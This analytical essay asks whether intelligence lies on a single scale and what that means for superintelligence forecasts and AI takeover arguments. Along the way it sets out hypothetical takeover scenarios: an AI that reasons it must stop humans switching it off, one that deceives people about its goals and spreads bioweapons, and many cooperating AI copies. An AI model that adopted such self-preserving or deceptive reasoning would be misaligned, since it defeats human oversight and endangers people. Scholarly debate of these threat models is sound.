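In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022), an exchange on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. Whether a basketball tactic is clever depends on whether the team is trying to win or lose, and a tactic that works under professional rules may fail under college rules. Pinker infers that "there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments". He therefore expects progress to bring "better and better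 gadgets" rather than one algorithm that can do everything.

The inference is hasty, because different goals often require the same abilities. Someone who gets better at reading, arithmetic and planning gets better at pursuing thousands of goals. The number of intelligences depends on how much different tasks have in common, which we can't learn from a definition.

Aaronson admitted that he had no principled definition of superintelligence and offered an example instead. He imagined an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would say, but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. Aaronson added equally fast versions of John von Neumann, Jane Austen and others, all able to work with thousands of copies of themselves. He thought such a group would soon dominate the world's intellectual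 life, and that this was enough to call its members superintelligent.

Pinker replied that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein". Einstein proposed a world government as a remedy for the threat of war, and getting that advice in seconds rather than years would not improve it. Pinker also doubted that speed would help much with science, because the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. If the number doubles with every extra bit needed to state a theory, a machine a thousand times faster can search theories only about ten bits longer in the same time, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

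Aaronson answered that Einstein did not search blindly. The simulated Einstein would have the real one's talent for finding shortcuts even before being sped up, so the size of the search space is no objection. Aaronson is right about this, but Pinker also argued that theories need data. Particle accelerator experiments and clinical trials would still take as long as they do now, and so "speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science a thousandfold". Aaronson had already said that his Einstein would have to wait a very long subjective time for experimental results. The two therefore agree on much of what such a machine could do. The need for data would slow the machine's effect on the world without reducing how far its thinking outpaced ours.

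The exchange continued in July 2022 in Aaronson's *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, after the writer Sarah Constantin pointed out that Pinker himself defends the general factor (g). This is the statistical component that reflects how far people's scores on different mental tests rise and fall together. Constantin asked why, if g measures something real, it shouldn't be extended beyond the most intelligent human.

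Pinker answered that g describes differences among people and doesn't explain how anyone thinks. He compared it to a magazine's overall rating of a car, which is possible because cars with powerful engines tend to have good suspension and sound systems too. The rating does not explain how engines work, and nobody can design a "supervehicle" by extrapolating it. He added that simple programs had beaten people at parts of IQ tests, such as recalling strings of digits, since the 1970s, and that none of this would help cure cancer. The writer Richard Hanania later suggested to Pinker that poor objections to g had primed people to defend the idea that intelligence lies on a single scale across species and machines.

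The car analogy shows that an overall rating is not a mechanism, but the rating may still be useful for prediction. If a larger budget improves both a manufacturer's engines and its sound systems, a car's overall rating can help predict the quality of each. Pinker thinks that g probably reflects the overall efficiency of the brain, which affects many abilities at once, as the budget does. The amount of computing and data used in training might do the same in AI, but only measurements can show whether it does.

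Pinker also compared superintelligence to the powers of Superman. Anyone can describe a being with flight, X-ray vision and enormous strength, and would recognise one, but that does not mean a single physiology could supply all these powers, or that athletes could acquire them by taking more steroids. Aaronson pointed out that this objection is about what can exist rather than what words mean.

He also imagined a nineteenth-century sceptic hearing about a device that would play music, keep a calendar, order food and perform difficult calculations. The sceptic might reasonably ask why one invention should do such different things, yet the programmable computer does them all. The example shows that a varied list of abilities is weak evidence for an equally varied set of mechanisms, though it doesn't prove that a single mechanism could produce all the abilities of a mind.

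### The letters of 2026

The argument resumed after Pinker criticised AI doom scenarios on social media in the autumn of 2026. On September 20, Alexander challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined in an open letter on September 26, calling such debates a spectator sport, "not an epistemic tool". He apologised for any offence but stood by his criticism of the scenarios, beginning with the AI that consumes human bodies to make paperclips.

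Pinker's letter also restated his objection to treating intelligence as a quantity that runs from animals through dull and smart people to AI, and then to a superintelligence with "perfect omniscience". He argued that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and not others, and that its knowledge of the world is limited to what observation and experiment can teach it. Alexander quoted this passage in his October 6 reply and said he needed only the ordinary sense in which GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3.

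Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires only that a system greatly outperform people, not that it know everything. People also learn by observation and experiment, so a system that had to do the same could still meet the definition. Pinker's point about knowledge is a stronger objection to scenarios in which an AI invents decisive technology by thought alone.

Pinker returned to the subject on November 23 in a much longer essay, in which he traces his scepticism about AI doom to his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018). Robbins's *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (2026), a satire written in the novelist's voice, awards him a point for calling intelligence a mechanism rather than an elixir. Pinker had already mocked the idea of intelligence as an "all-powerful elixir" in 2022, so his position on this point has changed little in four years.

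### Strange intelligence

Pinker calls general intelligence in machines a meaningless idea. The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel keep the idea but deny that one number can measure it. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) treats a system as more generally intelligent if it can achieve a wider range of goals in a wider range of environments. On this view, generality is a matter of degree along a very large number of dimensions.

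To turn those dimensions into one score, someone has to divide cognition into types of task and decide how much each counts. Suppose one system scores 90 out of 100 in mathematics and 30 in handling objects, while another scores 60 and 50. With equal weights, the first system leads by 60 to 55. If handling objects counts twice as much as mathematics, the second leads by about 53 to 50. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that for any plausible set of weights, another equally plausible set will give a very different result.

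They add that an exponential curve of intelligence makes no sense unless levels of intelligence can be ordered along the vertical axis. A forecaster who claims that intelligence doubles every year also needs a unit, because a ranking doesn't show how much greater one level is than another. Judges of a piano competition, for example, can agree on who came first, second and third without being able to say that the winner played twice as well as the runner-up.

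Making human ability the standard doesn't solve the problem. Humans can't sense electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and almost all human plans would fail in the deep sea or in interstellar space. A test of tasks that people value will put people near the top. The philosopher Tim Crane has raised similar doubts about the notion of intelligence, in an interview with Arnold (2026), *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*.

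Chilson and Schwitzgebel predict that AI will be a "strange intelligence" that combines superhuman and subhuman abilities. They illustrate this with adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that people see no difference but an image classifier mislabels them. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that the classifiers were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. This finding counts against critics who have taken the errors as proof that classifiers understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the errors to optical illusions, which nobody takes as evidence that humans lack intelligence.

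Their view therefore counts against some sceptical arguments as well as some alarming ones. Neither a high IQ score nor an absurd mistake shows whether a machine has broad abilities. They also endorse the philosopher Susan Schneider's warning that people who expect AI to become humanlike before it becomes dangerous might be caught off guard. A system could have formidable abilities while failing at things any child can do.

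Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument depends on different abilities correlating weakly. The weaker the correlation, the more information a single number leaves out. If abilities correlate strongly, most reasonable ways of weighting them will produce similar rankings. To support weak correlation, Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite the psychologist Howard Gardner, who holds that people have several separate intelligences. Pinker also rejects a single scale for machines, but he disagrees with them about the human evidence, accepting that people's test scores do correlate.

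### The no-free-lunch theorem

A mathematical result seems to support Kelly's claim about trade-offs. In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved several "no free lunch" theorems about search algorithms, which are procedures that look for the best option by trying one after another. If every possible way of assigning scores to a finite set of options is equally likely, any two algorithms that never try the same option twice perform equally well on average. An algorithm that does better on some problems must do correspondingly worse on others.

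For example, suppose three boxes each contain a prize or nothing, which gives eight possible arrangements. One player always opens the boxes from left to right, while another chooses each box based on what the last one contained. Both find a prize within two tries in six of the eight arrangements. Cleverness doesn't help, because when all arrangements are equally likely, an open box gives no information about a closed one.

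The neuroscientist Erik Hoel drew on the theorem in a 2017 essay, which he later updated on The Intrinsic Perspective. He concedes that the theorem treats all possible problems alike, however likely they are to arise, so he relies on a looser "No Free Lunch principle", that adapting a brain or a network to some problems generally makes it worse at others. He compares superintelligence to a "superorganism" that survives heat better than the bacteria of deep-sea vents, is hardier than a tardigrade and hunts better than a pack of orcas. He argues that evolution could never produce such an animal, even though it is easy to define.

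The theorem itself is no obstacle to superintelligence, because the real world is not a random draw from all possible problems. Almost all the assignments of scores in the theorem have no pattern, but real problems have many. Nearby places tend to have similar weather, for example, and yesterday's events help predict today's. If prizes usually turned up in the right-hand box, a player who learned this would beat one who didn't, with no matching loss on any problem that either of them ever met. A reader of Hoel's essay commented that the theorem doesn't stop humans from being better than lizards at a huge variety of problems.

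Hoel's looser principle is harder to dismiss, since no finite machine can be the best at everything. But trade-offs become unavoidable only when a design is already so good that it can't improve in one respect without getting worse in another. The same commenter notes that humans may be far from that limit. The superorganism is also a misleading comparison, because it has to beat a different species in every environment. A superintelligence has to beat the best humans in each field, who all have brains of the same basic design. The best chess player and the best chemist differ mainly in talent and training, so they are much more alike than a bacterium and an orca.

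Hoel now acknowledges that single AI systems do well at many tasks, and he expects to see human-equivalent general AI in his lifetime. He still thinks true superintelligence is impossible.

His essay also describes a theoretical measure that puts machine intelligence on a single scale. In 2007, the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed adding up an agent's performance in every environment that a computer could simulate, giving simpler environments more weight. An environment whose shortest description as a program takes K bits receives a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, so each extra bit halves the weight. Because the weights are unequal, the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't apply, and some agents score higher than others. However, the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, and a different language can change the ranking. Legg and Hutter's measure therefore provides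 a single scale, but it still depends on the arbitrary choice of weights that Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe.

### Two senses of "intelligence" in the takeover argument

An argument can also go wrong if the meaning of "intelligence" changes partway through. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon think this happens in the standard case for AI risk. They reduce that case to two premises in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021). The "singularity claim" is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control. Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Together, the premises are meant to show that a superintelligence might pursue goals that are fatal to humanity.

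Müller and Cannon accept both premises but think each is true only under a different sense of "intelligence". The singularity claim requires general intelligence, the broad human kind, which includes stepping back from a task to ask whether it is worth doing. The orthogonality thesis requires instrumental intelligence, skill at finding means to a given end. If the premises use the word in different senses, the conclusion does not follow.

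They think the argument still fails if it uses one sense of "intelligence" throughout. A generally intelligent machine could reflect on its goals, as people do, and might give up a monstrous one. A purely instrumental machine might never consider anything outside its task. A chess program has information only about chess, so it can't discover that seizing the electricity supply would help it win.

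Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with an imaginary "AlphaGo+++", a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go. The takeover argument works only if this machine could work out that it can't win if someone switches it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances, but would never conclude that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to suppose that the machine could reach the first two conclusions but not the third.

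The mathematician Olle Häggström replied the same year in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), arguing that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A machine that is good at achieving goals in the wider world will think about electricity, people and its own off-switch, because all of these affect its success. It can think about ethics too, but it will use its present goal to judge whether another goal is better. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips will consider whether switching to nature conservation would lead to more paperclips, and will usually find that it would not.

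Häggström separates two things that Müller and Cannon might mean when they call a thought inaccessible. The Go machine can consider the idea that killing people is bad. It won't accept the idea if "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", because in that sense the idea is false. If "bad" means "causes suffering", the machine can accept the idea and still not care.

This reply answers the charge that the argument is invalid, since understanding a value is different from holding it. An atheist scholar can know a religion's commandments better than most believers without feeling bound by any of them. Häggström admits he could be wrong if there are objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and feel compelled to obey. He doubts this but doesn't rule it out, so he treats it as a reason to lower the probability of catastrophe somewhat. Even if such truths exist,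 people might not be safe, because the true morality might favour replacing them with something happier.

Häggström defends only the modest conclusion that superintelligent AI poses some risk. The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which are likely. People build AI systems and train them on human writing, which may make some goals far more common than others. A confident prediction of takeover therefore needs separate evidence about the goals that real systems acquire.

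The thesis does not need a single scale either, although Bostrom's wording refers to a "level" of intelligence. One can restate it as the claim that a system with almost any set of abilities could have almost any goal.

### A strong conclusion and a weak one

The fact that intelligence has many dimensions does not make superintelligence a meaningless idea, although critics of the single scale sometimes conclude that it does. In a footnote, Häggström accepts that intelligence has many dimensions and says that an agent becomes more intelligent if it improves in at least one and gets worse in none. By a similar rule, a system that scored 95 in mathematics and 55 in handling objects would be ahead of both systems in the earlier example, whatever weight each ability had. This rule can't rank every pair of minds, such as a squirrel and a person, but it ranks a machine that beats the best people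 in every field above those people.

Most of the critics accept that superintelligence is a meaningful concept when they state their views carefully. Chilson and Schwitzgebel treat it as conceivable but less likely than a system with great strengths and some lasting gaps. Pinker says people could recognise it if they saw it. Even Kelly gives it a probability above zero, which he couldn't do if the term meant nothing.

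There is much better support for a weaker conclusion, that extending a single trend line from today's AI is not enough to predict superintelligence. An average can rise steeply while one of its components doesn't change. If a system's scores on nine abilities rise from 40 to 90 while its score on a tenth stays at 10, its average rises from 37 to 82. A graph of the average would show rapid progress towards superhuman performance, but not when, or whether, the tenth ability would catch up. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence allows a few gaps, since it requires superiority in "virtually all" domains. Someone who predicts superintelligence by a certain date must still give a reason to expect most of the lagging abilities to improve in time.

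## The case for takeover risk without a single scale of intelligence

People who fear an AI takeover can accept that no single number measures intelligence and still keep most of their argument, but they need another way to describe how machines could overtake people. Some of their proposals require machines to surpass people in nearly every ability, others in only a few, and one doesn't require a machine to surpass an individual person in any.

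### Newer models and older ones

When Pinker objected to treating intelligence as a quantity, Alexander replied that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the everyday sense. He argues that, in the same sense, GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and a model will eventually be more intelligent than people. He writes that his argument requires "nothing more complicated or philosophically dubious than this".

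Without a theory of intelligence, anyone can check that GPT-6 is more capable than GPT-3 by giving both models the same translation, program or sum and comparing the results. The claim that GPT-9 will be more capable still is a forecast, which Alexander supports with examples of past doubts about AI progress that proved wrong. In 2023, Pinker noted that the models of the day could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that they would improve exponentially. Alexander sets a graph of the progress since then beside this remark. These failed doubts are a good reason to distrust the next claim that models are about to stop improving, but they can't show how far the improvement will go.

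A model could improve steadily without ever passing people. A score that halves its distance to 100 each time, going from 50 to 75 to 87.5, keeps rising but never reaches 100. Alexander sees no compelling reason to put the ceiling just below human ability, and Bensinger and colleagues add evidence from the game of Go, in which AI went within a year from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest. Critics can reply that Go has exact rules, a clear winner and as many practice games as a computer can play. Abilities that are harder to score may level off lower, so each ability needs its own argument about where the ceiling is.

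Comparing a model with a person is also less clear than comparing two models. GPT-3 and GPT-6 are the same kind of system, and GPT-6 is better at almost everything. A model and a person differ far more, and each may be much better than the other at some things.

Even successive models can be hard to compare. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has the intelligence but "took steps back on many forms of usefulness", and that he still mostly uses a rival model. A newer model therefore need not be better at everything, though one mixed release is weak evidence against a years-long trend.

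### People and chimpanzees

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), whose title states their forecast. In an online supplement, *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, they say it is not a scalar, meaning a quantity that one number can describe. They concede that more computing hardware won't always produce a smarter AI, that greater intelligence may not bring equally greater power, and that capabilities can hit bottlenecks and plateaus.

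Yudkowsky and Soares deny that the lack of a single scale of intelligence makes people safe. Animal intelligence is not a single number either, yet humans have been to the Moon and chimpanzees have not. Yudkowsky and Soares think a similar gap could open between AI and people, whatever limits and complications AI turns out to have.

Their example shows that some minds are far ahead of others even if nobody can rank every pair. It also suggests that a species can dominate without leading in every ability. The squirrel in Kelly's essay can remember thousands of hiding places, which no person could do, but people decide whether to cut down the wood it lives in.

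The example does not show that a comparable gap exists above the human level. Deutsch would say that people have already crossed the only threshold, the ability to understand explanations. Much of the human advantage also comes from language and knowledge built up over generations, since a person who grew up alone in a forest would not dominate the chimpanzees there. But this second objection gives little reason to doubt the risk from AI, because AI systems start with much of humanity's written knowledge and can pass on what they learn by copying it.

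A better objection is that people design AI, test it and decide how much to put under its control, whereas chimpanzees did none of this with humans. Yudkowsky and Soares make their warning conditional on researchers and engineers continuing to race towards more capable systems.

### Better on every task

One mind can be ahead of another even without an overall score. Suppose, for example, that a person and two AI systems take tests of three abilities.

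| | Ability 1 | Ability 2 | Ability 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| System A | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| System B | 9 | 2 | 10 |

System A beats the person by one point on each of the three tests. If someone combines the scores using weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ that add up to 1, with none below zero, System A's overall lead is w₁ + w₂ + w₃, which is one point whatever the weights. Economists call this kind of superiority dominance. It does not need a unit of measurement, because System A would still be ahead on all three tests if we knew only who did better on each and not by how much.

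System B's lead over the person is 4w₁ − w₂ + w₃, where w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the weights given to the three abilities. With equal weights, System B leads by about 1.3 points. If the second ability counts for 80% and the others for 10% each, the person leads by 0.3. Whether System B is "smarter" than the person therefore depends on the choice of weights.

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and the forecast that Williams reports are both close to claims of dominance. The forecast is of systems that far outdo the best people at "virtually every cognitive task". The objections to adding up abilities apply instead to a system with a jagged profile, meaning a mix of superhuman and subhuman abilities, because it is like System B.

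Superintelligence requires more than outperforming one person, as System A does. Bostrom compares the machine with the best human in each field, and that is a different person from one field to the next. If the best human scores on the three tests are 8, 7 and 9, System A still beats the person in the table but loses to the specialists on two of the tests.

In another respect, Bostrom's definition is weaker than dominance, because "virtually all" allows exceptions. Even one exception makes the ranking depend on how the tests are weighted. But suppose a system leads by 20 points on nine tests and trails by 20 on a tenth. Its overall score is lower only if the tenth test counts for more than half of the total. If it trails by 80 on the tenth, that test must count for more than a fifth. A ranking can therefore hold under most reasonable weightings when a system leads on most tests and trails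 on only a few, by small margins.

Critics can still question how anyone counts the domains. Someone who counts twenty branches of mathematics as separate domains and all practical skill as one can easily report that machines lead in virtually all domains.

They can also point out that defining superintelligence as dominance gives no reason to expect it. Suppose each of ten abilities has a 90% chance of passing the best humans by some date. If the ten are independent, the chance that all of them pass is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and the chance that at least nine pass is about 74%. If one cause, such as more computing power, drives them all together, both figures rise towards 90%. A forecast of dominance therefore depends on how closely the abilities move together, even though dominance doesn't require a common scale.

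### One capacity that amplifies itself

Chalmers set out an argument for an intelligence explosion in 2010 and then restated it without assuming that intelligence exists. The restatement uses two capacities, G and H. G must be self-amplifying, meaning that a system with more of it can create systems with proportionately more of it. Chalmers suggests programming ability as an example. H can be any capacity people care about, such as skill at science or at taking over the world, provided that a large enough increase in G brings an increase in H. The argument also requires that people can build a first system with more of G than they have.

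Suppose people can build a system with δ times their own programming ability, where δ is greater than 1. If programming ability is self-amplifying, that system can build another with at least δ times its own ability. After n generations, the latest system has at least δⁿ times human ability. A hundredfold gain takes 49 generations if each is 10% better than the last, and 12 if each is 50% better.

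The connection between G and H can be loose. It only requires that, for every level of H, some level of G guarantees it. If each tenfold increase in programming ability added just one point to persuasion skill, enough programming ability would still produce any level of persuasion. The connection would fail if persuasion stopped improving at some point, however good the programming became.

Chalmers also allows an indirect connection, in which a system lacks H but can build another system that has it. This matters for jagged systems, because one that programs superbly but cannot persuade anyone might still build a specialist in persuasion.

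The restatement still needs a scale for G, because "proportionately more" makes sense only if one programmer can be, say, 10% better than another. A unit is easier to find for a single skill than for intelligence, and one candidate is the number of working programs completed in a day. But the choice of unit affects whether growth looks proportionate. Output that goes from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8 doubles every time, while its logarithm to base 2 goes from 0 to 1 to 2 to 3 and grows by smaller and smaller proportions. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's demand for a unit therefore applies here too, though only to a single skill rather than to intelligence as a whole.

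In *The Singularity*, a reply to 26 commentaries on his argument, Chalmers answers two other objections to measuring machine minds. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure of intelligence people devise will be centred on humans. Chalmers replies that such a measure would at least capture something humans care about. This is a good reply when the concern is takeover, which depends on the abilities people use to hold on to power rather than on abilities such as sensing electric fields in water. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen stressed that human intelligence depends on having a body. Chalmers answers that engineers could give an AI a robotic body or simulate its surroundings, though he admits that this may take more computing than simulating a brain alone.

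Chalmers is less sure of the proportionality thesis, his term for the claim that a gain in a system's ability produces an equal gain in the systems it can design. If the gains shrink from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and keep halving, the total improvement never exceeds about 21%. Chalmers thinks his argument may depend largely on this thesis, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators concentrated on it. However, the philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the growth assumptions behind Chalmers's and Bostrom's arguments are undersupported.

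Chalmers reports a parody that shows how the thesis could fail. A teacher at one of his talks in Berkeley applied Good's reasoning to teaching. If we could train a teacher better than any other, that teacher could train still better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects one, partly because a teacher who is 10% better than another won't necessarily produce pupils who teach 10% better. Chalmers suggests that the limits of the human brain may hold pupils back, and that AI design might differ in this respect. Whether it does is an engineering question, which we can't settle from the logic of the restatement.

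### A few abilities may be enough

A takeover might require only that a system be good enough at a few things, such as planning, persuasion, hacking and scientific research, without a self-amplifying capacity or a lead in most domains. The system would have to reach a certain level in each, but there would be no need to combine the levels into a single score. Suppose that the first and third abilities in the table are hacking and research, and the second is composing music. Being bad at composing music would not make System B any less dangerous. A jagged system can therefore be dangerous even though there is no answer to whether it is smarter than people.

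Rob Bensinger, the first author of *The Problem*, made an argument of this kind in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023). It concerns AI that can do science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) at a human level across the sciences. Human brains did not evolve to do astrophysics, and they are bad at some of the basic operations that STEM requires, such as multiplying even modest numbers. A machine could in principle hold thousands of mathematical structures in working memory at once, and engineers can optimise it directly for science. Bensinger concludes that such an AI would outperform human scientists as soon as it was invented, or shortly afterwards.

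He adds that a machine has several possible advantages, any one of which would be enough to take it past the human level. It might be faster, better at mathematics, better at designing hardware, or able to improve just by running on more of it. If there were four such advantages, each with an independent 50% chance of being decisive, the chance that at least one was decisive would be about 94%. But the chances are unlikely to be independent. If progress in some science depends on experiments that take years, for example, that weakens all four advantages.

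Bensinger's argument does not use a single scale of intelligence, but it does assume that abilities develop together. He accepts that someone could in principle build a narrow system that did the work of one hard science but could not reason about the others. In practice, he strongly expects general reasoners to come first, as they did in evolution. A critic who thinks AI will develop into many specialised minds can reject that expectation. Bensinger must also explain how excellence at science would give an AI control over people, since it has not given human scientists such control.

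Specific scenarios make it easier to examine the abilities a takeover would require. In the ending of "AI 2027" that Pinker quotes, the AI has to convince people that it shares their goals, run industry on a vast scale, spread biological weapons unnoticed and hunt down the survivors with drones. For each step, critics can ask whether a machine could do it, and whether people could prevent it even if the machine was brilliant at everything else. Defenders can answer that an AI that failed at one step might find another way or pay people to do it.

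Nobody knows exactly which abilities would be enough for a takeover, or how strong each would have to be. The required level also depends on the defenders, who will have AI systems of their own. Mowshowitz argues against trusting any fixed list of abilities. He reported in December 2026 that eight large technology companies and the US government were urging a rapid move to new forms of encryption after recent advances in code-breaking, and he warned that AI would gain further capabilities in ways that people had not considered in advance. This is a fair warning against feeling safe because AI lacks a particular skill, but the possibility of an unknown future skill isn't evidence that a takeover will happen.

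### Many copies at the human level

In the "supernumerosity" scenario of Cappelen and colleagues, millions of human-level AI systems control much of the economy and many weapons. The scenario does not require AI to exceed the best humans at anything. It also almost completely avoids the problem of measuring intelligence, because the number of systems and their speed have natural units. A program can work all 168 hours of the week, while a full-time employee works about 40, so a million copies could do the work of 4.2 million employees at human speed, or 42 million at ten times that speed.

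Chalmers similarly argues that even if there is no better way of thinking than the human way, speed and numbers alone might produce something close to superintelligence. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, achieved in five years. Five years is about 158 million seconds, so the same number of artificial geniuses would each have to think about 158 million times faster than the human ones. At ten million times human speed, which is Bostrom's ratio between electronic components and neurons, the thinking would take them about 16 seconds. But the project also had to build enormous plants to enrich uranium, and faster thinking could shorten that work only so far.

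Cappelen and colleagues' scenario still assumes that AI can reach the human level in the jobs that matter. As evidence that it will, they cite scaling laws, the finding that language models become predictably more accurate as developers train them with more computing power. A model can predict text accurately without being competent to run a power grid, so critics can ask for evidence about the jobs themselves. Copying also has a drawback, because a million copies of one model are likely to share the same blind spots, whereas a million people have different weaknesses and can catch one another's mistakes.

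The scenario also begins after people have handed over much of their control, which they could refuse to do. Cappelen and colleagues expect refusing to become harder as people build AI more deeply into their private lives, culture and economy. This is plausible for commerce, where a company that holds back may lose business to a rival. Governments have stronger reasons to keep people in charge of weapons, though an arms race could weaken those reasons.

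Having many copies of an AI would not be enough for a takeover unless the copies acted together. People would outnumber a few million AI systems by about a thousand to one, and many of the systems would work for rival companies and states. Copies from the same training might share goals and cooperate more easily than strangers do. But if their shared goal was to serve whoever employed them, copies working for rivals would be on opposite sides.

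People would also have more to bargain with than in a conflict with a superintelligence. The economist Robin Hanson has compared conflict between humans and machines to conflict between generations, and suggested handling it the same way, through contracts and law. Chalmers doubts that this would work, because very powerful machines might want nothing that people could offer and have little reason to respect human law. Both reasons depend on the machines being far more powerful than people. Systems of roughly human ability would at first need people to supply their electricity, make their chips and repair their data centres, so they would have a reason to keep an agreement for as long as they needed that help.

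## Whether abilities rise together in people, animals and AI models

A forecast that AI will surpass people at almost everything depends on whether its abilities improve together. Test scores can help show whether they do. Researchers who have looked for counterparts of the human general factor (g) in other animals and in language models have usually found them. The implications for future AI depend on what produces such a factor.

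### How to extract a general factor

The evidence comes from correlations between test scores. A correlation of 1 means that scores on two tests rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means that one score doesn't help predict the other. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reports that mental tests in people correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average, and that the general factor, g, accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation in scores.

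Suppose that three tests each correlate at 0.5 with the other two. A statistician first rescales each test's scores to have a variance (the usual measure of spread) of 1, which makes the total variance 3. The statistician then finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of this variance as possible. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise bigger weights would inflate the result. The three tests are interchangeable, so the best weights are equal, at 1/√3 each.

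The sum of the three scores has a variance of 6, made up of 3 from the tests themselves and 2 × 0.5 = 1 from each of the three pairs. Multiplying the sum by 1/√3 divides its variance by 3, which leaves 2. This weighted sum is the first principal component, and it accounts for 2 of the 3 units of variance, or two thirds. If the tests were uncorrelated, it would account for one third. For k tests with an average correlation of r, the first component accounts for at least (1 + (k − 1)r)/k of the variance, and exactly that much when all the correlations are equal.

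Factor analysis, a related method, attributes a smaller share of the variance in the same scores to g. It treats each score as the sum of a shared part, λg, and a part peculiar to the test. Two tests with the same λ correlate at λ², so a correlation of 0.5 means g accounts for half of the variance rather than two thirds. Percentages from the two methods are therefore not directly comparable.

### A general factor without a general ability

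The psychologist Charles Spearman, who described the pattern in 1904, came to think of g as a kind of mental energy. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that the same pattern could arise from many separate abilities. In his sampling model, each test draws on a sample of these abilities, and two tests correlate because their samples overlap.

Suppose, for example, that memory, vocabulary and speed vary independently from person to person, and by equal amounts. Recalling a story takes memory and vocabulary, a timed crossword takes vocabulary and speed, and a card-matching game takes speed and memory. Each score is the sum of the two abilities involved. Any two tests share one ability, so they correlate at 0.5, and the first component again accounts for two thirds of the variance. Yet no ability contributes to all three tests, and the component is just an average of three unrelated abilities.

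Spearman's and Thomson's explanations fit the same correlations, so to tell them apart a researcher has to change an ability and see which scores change. If g is one ability, improving it raises every score. If Thomson is right, improving one ability raises scores only on the tests that use it. In the example, a better vocabulary helps with the story and the crossword but not with card matching.

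### What the animal studies measured

Alexander uses animal studies to argue that the general factor is not unique to humans. He mentions work on rats and cites two studies that compare species, one of primates and one that includes birds. He takes these two studies to confirm that a general factor exists across animal species, so that chimpanzees really are smarter than mice or ants.

The primate study is strong evidence for part of this. In *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence*, Reader, Hager and Laland (2011) compared 62 species using published reports of behaviour rather than tests. They searched more than 4,000 articles, published over 75 years, for reports of innovation, social learning, tool use and extractive foraging (getting at hidden or embedded food). They took reports of tactical deception from an earlier compilation. Then they adjusted the counts for how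 much attention each species had received, because well-studied species appear in more reports.

The correlations between the five measures ranged from 0.51 to 0.74, and a single component accounted for 65% of the variance. Apes scored highest as a group, but capuchins, baboons and macaques also did well. Reader and colleagues infer from this that high intelligence evolved at least four times. A species' score tended to rise with its brain volume and its performance on learning tasks in captivity, so the reports probably reflect ability.

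In counts of reports, a few species can produce much of the correlation if they score very high on several measures and most others score close to zero. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* reports that three genera (chimpanzees and bonobos, orangutans, and capuchins) supplied 96% of the cases of primate tool use in an earlier collection by Reader and Laland. The evidence that the most inventive primates are also the best social learners is stronger than the evidence that abilities rise together across all 62 species.

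In a 2014 study, Evan MacLean and colleagues tested 567 animals from 36 species, including birds, on two self-control tasks. In one, an animal saw food go into the same container several times and then into a different one, and had to resist reaching for the old place. In the other, it had to take food from the open end of a transparent cylinder instead of reaching for it through the side. Species with larger brains tended to do better. The researchers did not look for a general factor, and two tasks can't establish one, because any positive correlation between two scores produces a first component with more than half of the variance. Alexander fairly describes the study as extending "something similar" to birds, but it does not confirm a general factor.

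Abilities can also vary together within a species for reasons that need not explain differences between species. In *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues (2009) gave a battery of tasks to cotton-top tamarins, which are small South American monkeys. Reader and colleagues report that individual monkeys' results varied together across 11 tasks. Differences in health or nutrition, which affect the whole brain, could produce such a pattern within a species.

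The wider literature mostly supports Alexander. *Differences in cognitive abilities among primates are concentrated on G* (Fernandes, Woodley and te Nijenhuis, 2014) reports that the great majority of studies that looked for a general factor within or among primate groups found one. *The evolution of general intelligence*, a review, also finds that recent results in rodents and primates fit the idea of a general factor, but cautions that researchers still need to validate interpreting it as general intelligence, particularly in primates.

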